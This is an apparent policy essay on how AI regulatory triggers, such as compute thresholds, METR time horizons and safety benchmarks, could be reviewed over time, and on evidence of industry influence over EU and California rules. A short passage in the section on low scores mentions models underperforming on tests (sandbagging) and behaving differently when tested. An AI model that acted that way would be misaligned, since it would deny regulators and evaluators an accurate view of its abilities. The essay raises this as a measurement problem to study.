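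The second rate is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the computation needed for the same capability falls severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. If it fell tenfold a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^22 after three years. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a still higher rate, though a participant in the discussion of it thought benchmark-based estimates of this kind were too high and an estimate of threefold a year was too low.

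Officials can predict roughly how far the largest models will exceed a threshold, but not how soon a small model will match an older, larger one.

### How many models the thresholds catch

The earlier count of 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP covers models up to mid-2025. Epoch AI couldn't rule out another 22, though they were probably below the threshold. Only two models on its list have an estimate above 10^26: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the model was above California's threshold of 10^26.

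Many developers don't publish enough detail to calculate how much computation they used to train a model, so Epoch AI sometimes infers it from the model's test scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training computation it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Two forecasts suggest how quickly the number of models above compute thresholds will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers "notable" models, such as highly cited or record-setting ones, and includes a conservative and an aggressive scenario. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also covers the European threshold.

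| Threshold | Date | Number of models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Mid-2025 | 33, and perhaps 22 more | Epoch AI |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10^26 | Mid-2025 | 2 with a numerical estimate | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (scenarios: 10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | Start of 2030 | Over 200 (scenarios: 61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

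A regulator that planned to examine each model closely could perhaps manage 30, but hardly 200.

### A plan for regular adjustment

In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts on how to identify systemic-risk models. In one of them, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a regulator can evaluate only a limited number, and they think older models above 10^25 FLOP probably pose no systemic risk.

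Erben and colleagues would then review the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training has become. Each review would have to allow for future growth. If training runs grow fourfold a year, they double in six months, so a threshold that is right at one review will be too low by the next. Since a large run takes two to six months, they also want the regulator to publish the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall.

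They also considered a formula, such as setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch AI has listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10^25. The threshold would update without a meeting, but the formula ignores gains in efficiency, and companies might time their disclosures to move the threshold. One company's huge run would also raise the threshold for every other company, even though their models were no safer than before.

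Raising the threshold tenfold to 10^26, as proposed, would offset only about 17 months of growth in the largest training runs if their compute keeps growing fivefold a year. This supports the case for frequent reviews.

I am less sure which direction the threshold should move. Erben and colleagues assume that training runs are growing faster than efficiency, though they admit that the measurements are very uncertain. If efficiency now improves tenfold a year and training runs grow fivefold, the assumption is wrong. They name efficiency outpacing training runs as one of two developments that could undermine their approach. Even then, they would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would cover many old models. They would instead have the Commission use its power to designate dangerous smaller models one by one, which makes sense only if the Commission can find them.

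### What to count

The arithmetic itself is fairly simple. For most language models, one pass through the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a piece of text), and the pass that corrects the parameters takes about four. Total training computation is therefore roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. A regulator can check this against a second estimate based on the number of chips, their speed, how long they ran and how fully the developer used them. The two methods usually agree within a factor of two, even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs.

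Deciding which computation belongs in the total is harder. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, so the combined model's total would be 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26. They accept that a developer could use this rule to hide computation, but know of nobody who does. They would also exclude computation used to generate general-purpose artificial training data, although the preamble to the AI Act mentions such data as a way to improve a model.

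A shift towards improving existing models after the main training run, with little extra computation, could also undermine their approach. In 2025 they saw no sign that this had broken the link between computation and capability, but later training was already taking a larger share of the computation. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the computation for its R1 model on later training to improve the model's reasoning.

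That later training counts towards the threshold, but the computation a model uses to answer questions doesn't. Erben and colleagues consider that computation outside the scope of a rule aimed at developers, because the people who use a model decide how long it runs. Its exclusion matters more as running models gets cheaper. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew almost twice as much over the year as the raw computing capacity of its chips, which grew 2.6-fold.

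Some risks depend more on how many people use a model than on what it can do. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions a model's reach, and its Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users there. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another of the six studies, is about this measure. A user count doesn't become obsolete as algorithms improve, and it suits harms that grow with the audience, such as manipulation. But nobody can count users before release, or reliably count them after a developer publishes a model's parameters. A user count would also miss a model that was dangerous even with only one user.

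### Measuring ability in hours of work

METR's time horizon is the best-known direct measure of what AI agents can do. foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes three steps:

1. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each of many tasks.
2. They estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the length of the task.
3. They find the length at which that chance is 50 per cent, or another chosen level. This is the model's time horizon.

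The length of the horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50 per cent horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80 per cent horizon, so the 80 per cent horizon is only a quarter as long. A law that set a limit in hours would also have to state the success rate.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

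The rest of the update's title says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is saturation, when the leading models solve nearly everything in a test and their scores no longer show which is more capable. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted its coding and optimization tasks. If horizons keep doubling at the current pace, the 27-hour horizon will reach about 270 hours within a year. METR would then need tasks that take a skilled person nearly seven working weeks, and would have to pay people to do them.

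New tasks solve saturation but change what the test measures. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better set of tasks. That is acceptable for research, but if a statute relied on the horizon, legal duties could start or stop applying to a model because METR had changed its test. Freezing the test would be worse, because an outdated measure can stay in law for years. The United States kept one for computer speed in its export rules for about a decade after experts had criticized it.

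### How precise the horizon is

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Some of those times rest on very few attempts, and METR estimated the times for tasks where nobody succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

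Whether that is good enough depends on the use. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. A trigger requiring a review once any model reached a 50-hour horizon might therefore fire about four months early or late. That error is short compared with most of the delays in earlier sections.

The same error would matter far more if the law imposed duties on each model that crossed the threshold. A developer whose model measured 60 hours could plausibly argue that the true figure was 30. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, which predates the November update, similarly objects that METR's ranges for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlapped substantially, although the later model was plainly better.

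Success on these tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress. Naam converted scores on a general capability index into horizons instead of using METR's own measurements, so the conversion may account for some of the gap.

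METR's own results also support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures, but cautions that AI progress may have sped up less on work whose results are hard to check. Developers can most easily train models by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark, and these tasks are also the easiest to put in a test.

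This gives drafters a reason to choose triggers based on how well testers can check the ability. A trigger for automated research will be harder to apply than one for cyber-attacks, because testers can tell fairly clearly whether a model can break into a test network, but whether it can do a research scientist's work is partly a matter of taste and judgment.

### Why a low score proves little

A model's score depends on how testers phrase the question, what background they supply, whether they let the model reason at length and whether they give it access to tools. Erben and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded if it had been tested differently. A high score is much stronger evidence that a model has an ability, at least if the model hadn't already seen the answers.

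Models can also behave differently when tested than they do in ordinary use. Developers can train or instruct a model to underperform, known as sandbagging, or submit a different version from the one they sell. A legal trigger would make these problems worse. High scores now attract customers, but if a high score on a particular test brought new duties, developers would have a reason to want a low one.

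Erben and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks into one score, standardizing the prompts, and specifying when a developer must test and which version of the model to use. Some test designers also keep some of their questions private. Tests can still give a false low score even with these measures, which is one reason AI companies have applied safeguards when they couldn't rule out a dangerous ability.

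Measuring general ability is also different from measuring danger. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another Joint Research Centre study, Vanschoren (2025) warns that a model below the frontier on general tests might still help with a cyber-attack or a nuclear weapon. Vanschoren therefore proposes adding safety benchmarks, which test for specific kinds of harm. One survey lists 144 sets of safety tests, but many cover narrow topics, and AI models wrote many of the questions, which can make them unreliable. Cybersecurity tests are fairly mature, while tests for harmful manipulation are at an early stage.

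### False alarms and missed cases

The choice of trigger affects how many harmless models a rule catches and how many dangerous ones it misses. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. A compute threshold catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 30 per cent of the harmless ones. A capability test catches 70 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the threshold's.

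| Duties apply if the model | Dangerous models missed, of 10 | Harmless models caught, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds the compute threshold | 2 | 27 |
| Fails the capability test | 3 | 9 |
| Does either | 0.6 | 33 |
| Does both | 4.4 | 3 |
| Exceeds the threshold, unless the developer shows it is harmless | 2.8 | 11 |

("Fails" here means that the test finds a dangerous ability.)

The last row shows a rebuttable presumption, like the one in Article 51 of the EU AI Act, on the assumption that developers rebut it for 60 per cent of the harmless models above the threshold and, wrongly, for 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. Compared with the threshold alone, this removes more than half of the false alarms and adds less than one missed case. The presumption also makes developers, who know their models best, pay for the evidence.

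A presumption does not cover the two dangerous models below the threshold, but the AI Act lets the Commission designate such models. If the Commission found one of the two, the number of dangerous models missed would fall from 2.8 to 1.8.

The 0.6 figure is probably too optimistic. A small specialized model could stay below the compute threshold and score unremarkably on general tests, so the two measures would tend to miss the same cases. Tests for specific dangers would reduce the overlap, but they cost more. Vanschoren would limit the most expensive ones to models that reach a set level of general capability or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

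The best balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on what the trigger does. 33 false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for missing almost nothing if the trigger requires only a report and further tests, but they would be much harder to justify if it blocks a release.

### The cost in legal certainty

The main objection to combined triggers is that developers can't tell in advance which rules will apply. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before training that a run will cross the compute threshold. But it can't know how the finished model will score on a safety test, or how the Commission will judge the result. California's criteria for reviewing its definitions give weight to this kind of predictability. EU legislators rejected a trigger for the high-risk duties because of uncertainty about dates.

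The right to rebut a presumption is also hard to use early. A developer that notifies the Commission before training has no model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer could compare its planned model with existing ones, but the comparison would be weakest for a model larger than any before it, which is the case that matters most.

I think the objection is stronger against some combinations than others. A rebuttable presumption leaves a developer no worse off than a fixed threshold would, because a developer that doesn't want to contest the presumption can comply once it crosses the threshold. The uncertainty falls on developers below the threshold, whose models the Commission can designate on evidence they may not foresee. Legislators could give these developers a notice period before the new duties began, but a dangerous model would stay under the lighter rules until the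 notice period ended.

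## Who influences the reviews

Even when a test of AI capability is reliable, somebody must still decide whether the law should change, and developers have a large stake in that decision. This gives reason to suspect that they will capture the reviews, though nobody knows how often capture happens in any field because it is hard to prove.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers blame capture for almost any regulatory failure without looking closely at the evidence. They compare this to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a son arguing bitterly with his father days before the father was murdered, the police should investigate the son, but a court couldn't convict him on the argument alone.

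Carpenter and Moss ask for three things before anyone claims that an industry has captured a rule:

- a definition of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute;
- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- evidence that the industry worked for the change and plausibly caused a good part of it.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule at all, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good but less than it would have done without the industry's influence.

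The industry may want a change that the evidence also supports, so its approval alone doesn't show that it captured the review. If a compute threshold covers many harmless models, raising it will please developers and may also be the right decision. To show capture, a critic would have to explain why the higher threshold was worse for the public and then trace the increase to something the developers did.

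A rule that stays the same is just as hard to interpret. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the American limits on cotton dust once they complied with them. His explanation was that the cost of compliance kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits could also have survived through inertia, because the American system makes any change difficult, or because the public supported them. Any of these explanations could apply when a review of an AI law ends in no change.

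Evidence that an industry hoped to capture its regulator doesn't prove that it succeeded. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway regulator, because he expected it to become more sympathetic to the railways as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

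### What the studies of lobbying found

The main statistical studies look at how American agencies write new rules. Researchers can compare what commenters on a proposal asked for with what changed in the final rule.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) covers more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. The effect was stronger when a larger share of the comments came from business.

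*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee, 2015) examines a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews important rules before agencies issue them. Outside groups can lobby the office during this review. In a sample of more than 1,500 rules, lobbying was associated with changes to the rule. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had.

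Evidence of business influence on rulemaking is mixed. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 EPA standards for toxic air pollutants and found that the agency had, on average, about 170 times as many informal contacts with industry as with public interest groups. But *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (Golden, 1998) examined the comments on 11 rules and found no undue business influence, even though businesses sent most of the comments on many of them.

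These studies make it likely that business influences rules, but they do not establish capture. Businesses may send better evidence than other groups, or lobby hardest where a proposal has an obvious flaw. None of the studies compares the final rules with an independent account of what the public interest required.

They also cover the writing of rules, not the reviews that revision clauses require. Nobody appears to have measured how often mandated reviews are captured. An essay in ProMarket names two obstacles to calculating a capture rate: researchers have no agreed measure of capture, and there are no qualified auditors to apply one without bias.

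Counting the reviews that industry won would not measure how often it had captured the process. Suppose industry gets the result it wants in 40 of 100 reviews, and an impartial panel reading the same evidence agrees with 30 of those results. At most 10 of the 40 could then be cases of capture, and some of those might be honest mistakes. The count would also leave out reviews that never took place because industry had discouraged them.

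The 2002 review that raised the export limit for computers comes closer to regulatory capture than any other review described so far. An industry letter prompted it, and officials did not base the new limit on the military uses that Congress had told them to study. It still isn't a clear case of capture, because the old limit may have protected nothing by then.

### What the public gains from industry influence

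Shielding reviewers from industry can also reduce the information they receive. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues that companies pay to produce useful information because it may help them influence regulators. In the formal model in *Regulatory capture and quality*, making a regulator immune to capture is not generally the best policy, because the industry then has less reason to supply information.

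Suppose a regulator working alone would set a limit 2 units too high or too low, and the harm equals the square of the error, so it is 4. The industry's data would reveal the right limit, but its lobbying would move the regulator 1 unit away from it, so the harm would fall to 1. If the lobbying moved the limit by 3 units instead, the harm would be 9, and the regulator would have done better without the data.

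The trade-off matters a great deal for AI because developers hold most of the evidence about their own models. But a legislature can reduce it if, as drug regulators do, it requires developers to disclose test results instead of relying on what they volunteer.

### How California's clause changed

SB 53 began with a stronger revision clause than the one that became law. According to the July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general would have had to update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation from 2027, and could have used measures other than computation. But the Legislature would still have had to vote to bring smaller developers, or those behind the frontier, under the law, even if the attorney general found that they posed a substantial risk of catastrophe.

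Amendments on 5 September replaced this power with the Department of Technology's yearly report. The committee's September analysis lists the change among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table compares some of these changes with the objections in the Business Software Alliance's letter of 21 August, *Senate Bill 53* (2025). The alliance's members include OpenAI and Microsoft.

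| Subject | Before September | After | The alliance's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the definitions | Attorney general, by regulation | Department recommends to the Legislature | Mentioned without a specific objection |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Opposed as premature |
| A model's first crossing of the developer's own danger threshold | Developer reports it as a safety incident | No longer a safety incident | Opposed the definition of an incident as vague |
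| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million | Mentioned without a specific objection |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Not mentioned |

Under the capability trigger in the third row, developers would have had to report each first crossing to the attorney general within 15 days, which would have given the state a record of these crossings.

Applying Carpenter and Moss's standard to the attorney general's loss of power requires a definition of the public interest. The expert group that Governor Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 offers a good one. It recommended that policymakers have ways to update the numbers in AI laws and to replace the measures altogether. By that definition, the amendment was a step backwards, because a report changes the law only if the Legislature passes a bill. Some legislators may sincerely disagree and think the body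 that wrote a law should decide whom it covers.

It is harder to show that industry caused the change. The committee's phrase is good evidence that opponents influenced the amendments as a whole. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that tech industry lobbying preceded the weakening of the bill. But none of the five concerns in the alliance's letter was about the attorney general's power.

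The governor's staff may also have wanted the change. Adam Billen of Encode, a group that sponsored the bill, told the committee that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Newsom had already vetoed a bill that would have let a state body reset the threshold, although he called adaptability "critical" in his veto message.

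The industry was also divided. Anthropic supported the amended bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still opposed it unless the Legislature changed it further. The opponents argued that a revenue test would miss small companies with dangerous models, and some supporters of stricter rules would agree.

The evidence shows that opponents influenced SB 53, but it doesn't prove that they captured its revision clause. If they did, the capture was weak, because the law still requires more of developers than California did before.

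Influence at this stage can matter more than influence over any later review. Under the original clause, companies that wanted to keep the threshold would have had to persuade the attorney general every time. Now they need only one committee, one chamber or the governor to stop a bill.

### Lobbying over the European threshold

In Europe, the industry submission *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* urged the Commission to raise the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, ideally before the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The three-page paper doesn't name its author, but an entry in Germany's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025.

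Five weeks later, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The timing suggests that Microsoft may have influenced Germany, but Germany may have held this view before Microsoft wrote, and it had its own companies to protect.

Bertuzzi reports that several independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. Supporting a revision doesn't necessarily mean supporting a higher threshold, but Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission's science service, recommended the same figure as Microsoft. They also agreed with Microsoft that developers shouldn't have to count the computation used to generate general-purpose training data.

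The European threshold is still 10^25, so policy hasn't moved towards the industry's interest and the case doesn't meet the standard. If the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26, a critic will still have to show that the experts were wrong. Better training methods are one reason to think they might be, but an official could reject that argument without being influenced by Microsoft.

Another request in the same paper might matter more. A draft code of practice let developers skip some safety work on a modified version of a model they had already assessed. One condition was that the new version score no higher than the original on any general benchmark. Microsoft wanted to require this only in a majority of relevant categories, and suggested six categories. A modified model could then improve in two of them, such as software engineering and acting autonomously, and still meet the condition.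 The draft had other protections, including a rule against changes that developers could reasonably expect to raise general capability. Few people outside the industry are likely to notice a change from "all" to "a majority", whereas a tenfold rise in the threshold would make news.

### Distortion without lobbying

Neglecting a review can benefit the industry if the old rule suits it, even if the industry did nothing to cause the neglect. A weak duty and a lack of penalties are probably enough to explain most of the missed section 610 reviews. Neglect can also hurt the industry. Microsoft wanted the European threshold revised, so the Commission's inaction is hard to blame on Microsoft.

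Lack of staff has similar effects. The European unit that gained powers to examine advanced models in August 2026 had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the forecast of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is right and the unit doesn't grow, each person would have about three to nine models to watch. They would have to rely heavily on what developers told them, and the resulting review might favor developers even if nobody had lobbied.

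A change of government can also reverse a review, as the dispute over American vehicle standards showed. Such reversals are hard to classify because an elected government may define the public interest differently from the last one. If a president promised voters cheaper cars and then loosened emission limits, critics could call the decision wrong, but the carmakers' approval alone would not show capture. The distinction also affects which remedy would work, since limits on lobbying would not have prevented President Trump from revoking Biden's AI order, and more staff would not stop a determined industry from weakening a bill.

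### How well the safeguards have worked

Independent panels have a good record when the government can't easily replace their members or ignore their advice, as with America's air crash investigators. EPA's air quality advisers have less protection, since a new Administrator replaced the whole committee in 2021. The EU AI Act's scientific panel has a similar weakness, because the Commission selects its members.

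Panel members can also have ties to the industry. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) studied the votes of nearly 1,400 advisers between 1997 and 2011. Advisers with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted in its favor about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those without ties. Advisers who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. A ban on every link to industry might therefore exclude useful experts for little gain. This matters in AI because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer.

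Publishing the evidence makes influence easier to detect but doesn't reliably stop it. GAO criticized the reasons for higher computer export limits four times, and the limits went up anyway. But without public records, nobody could have carried out Haeder and Yackee's study or found out who wrote the Microsoft paper. Publishing takes little effort, and an AI agency could also release its draft findings before it meets companies, so that outsiders can see what changes afterwards.

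Deadlines that courts can enforce have a strong record of reducing delay, as EPA's air quality and toxic pollution reviews showed. They do little to prevent regulatory capture, because a court can't tell the agency what to conclude.

Tight deadlines may also make reviews worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) examined the FDA's target dates for deciding on new drugs. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The estimate was very imprecise because withdrawals are rare, and FDA staff disputed the data. If hurried reviewers do make more mistakes, an AI agency with few staff and a yearly deadline could finish its reviews on time but rely even more on what companies tell it.
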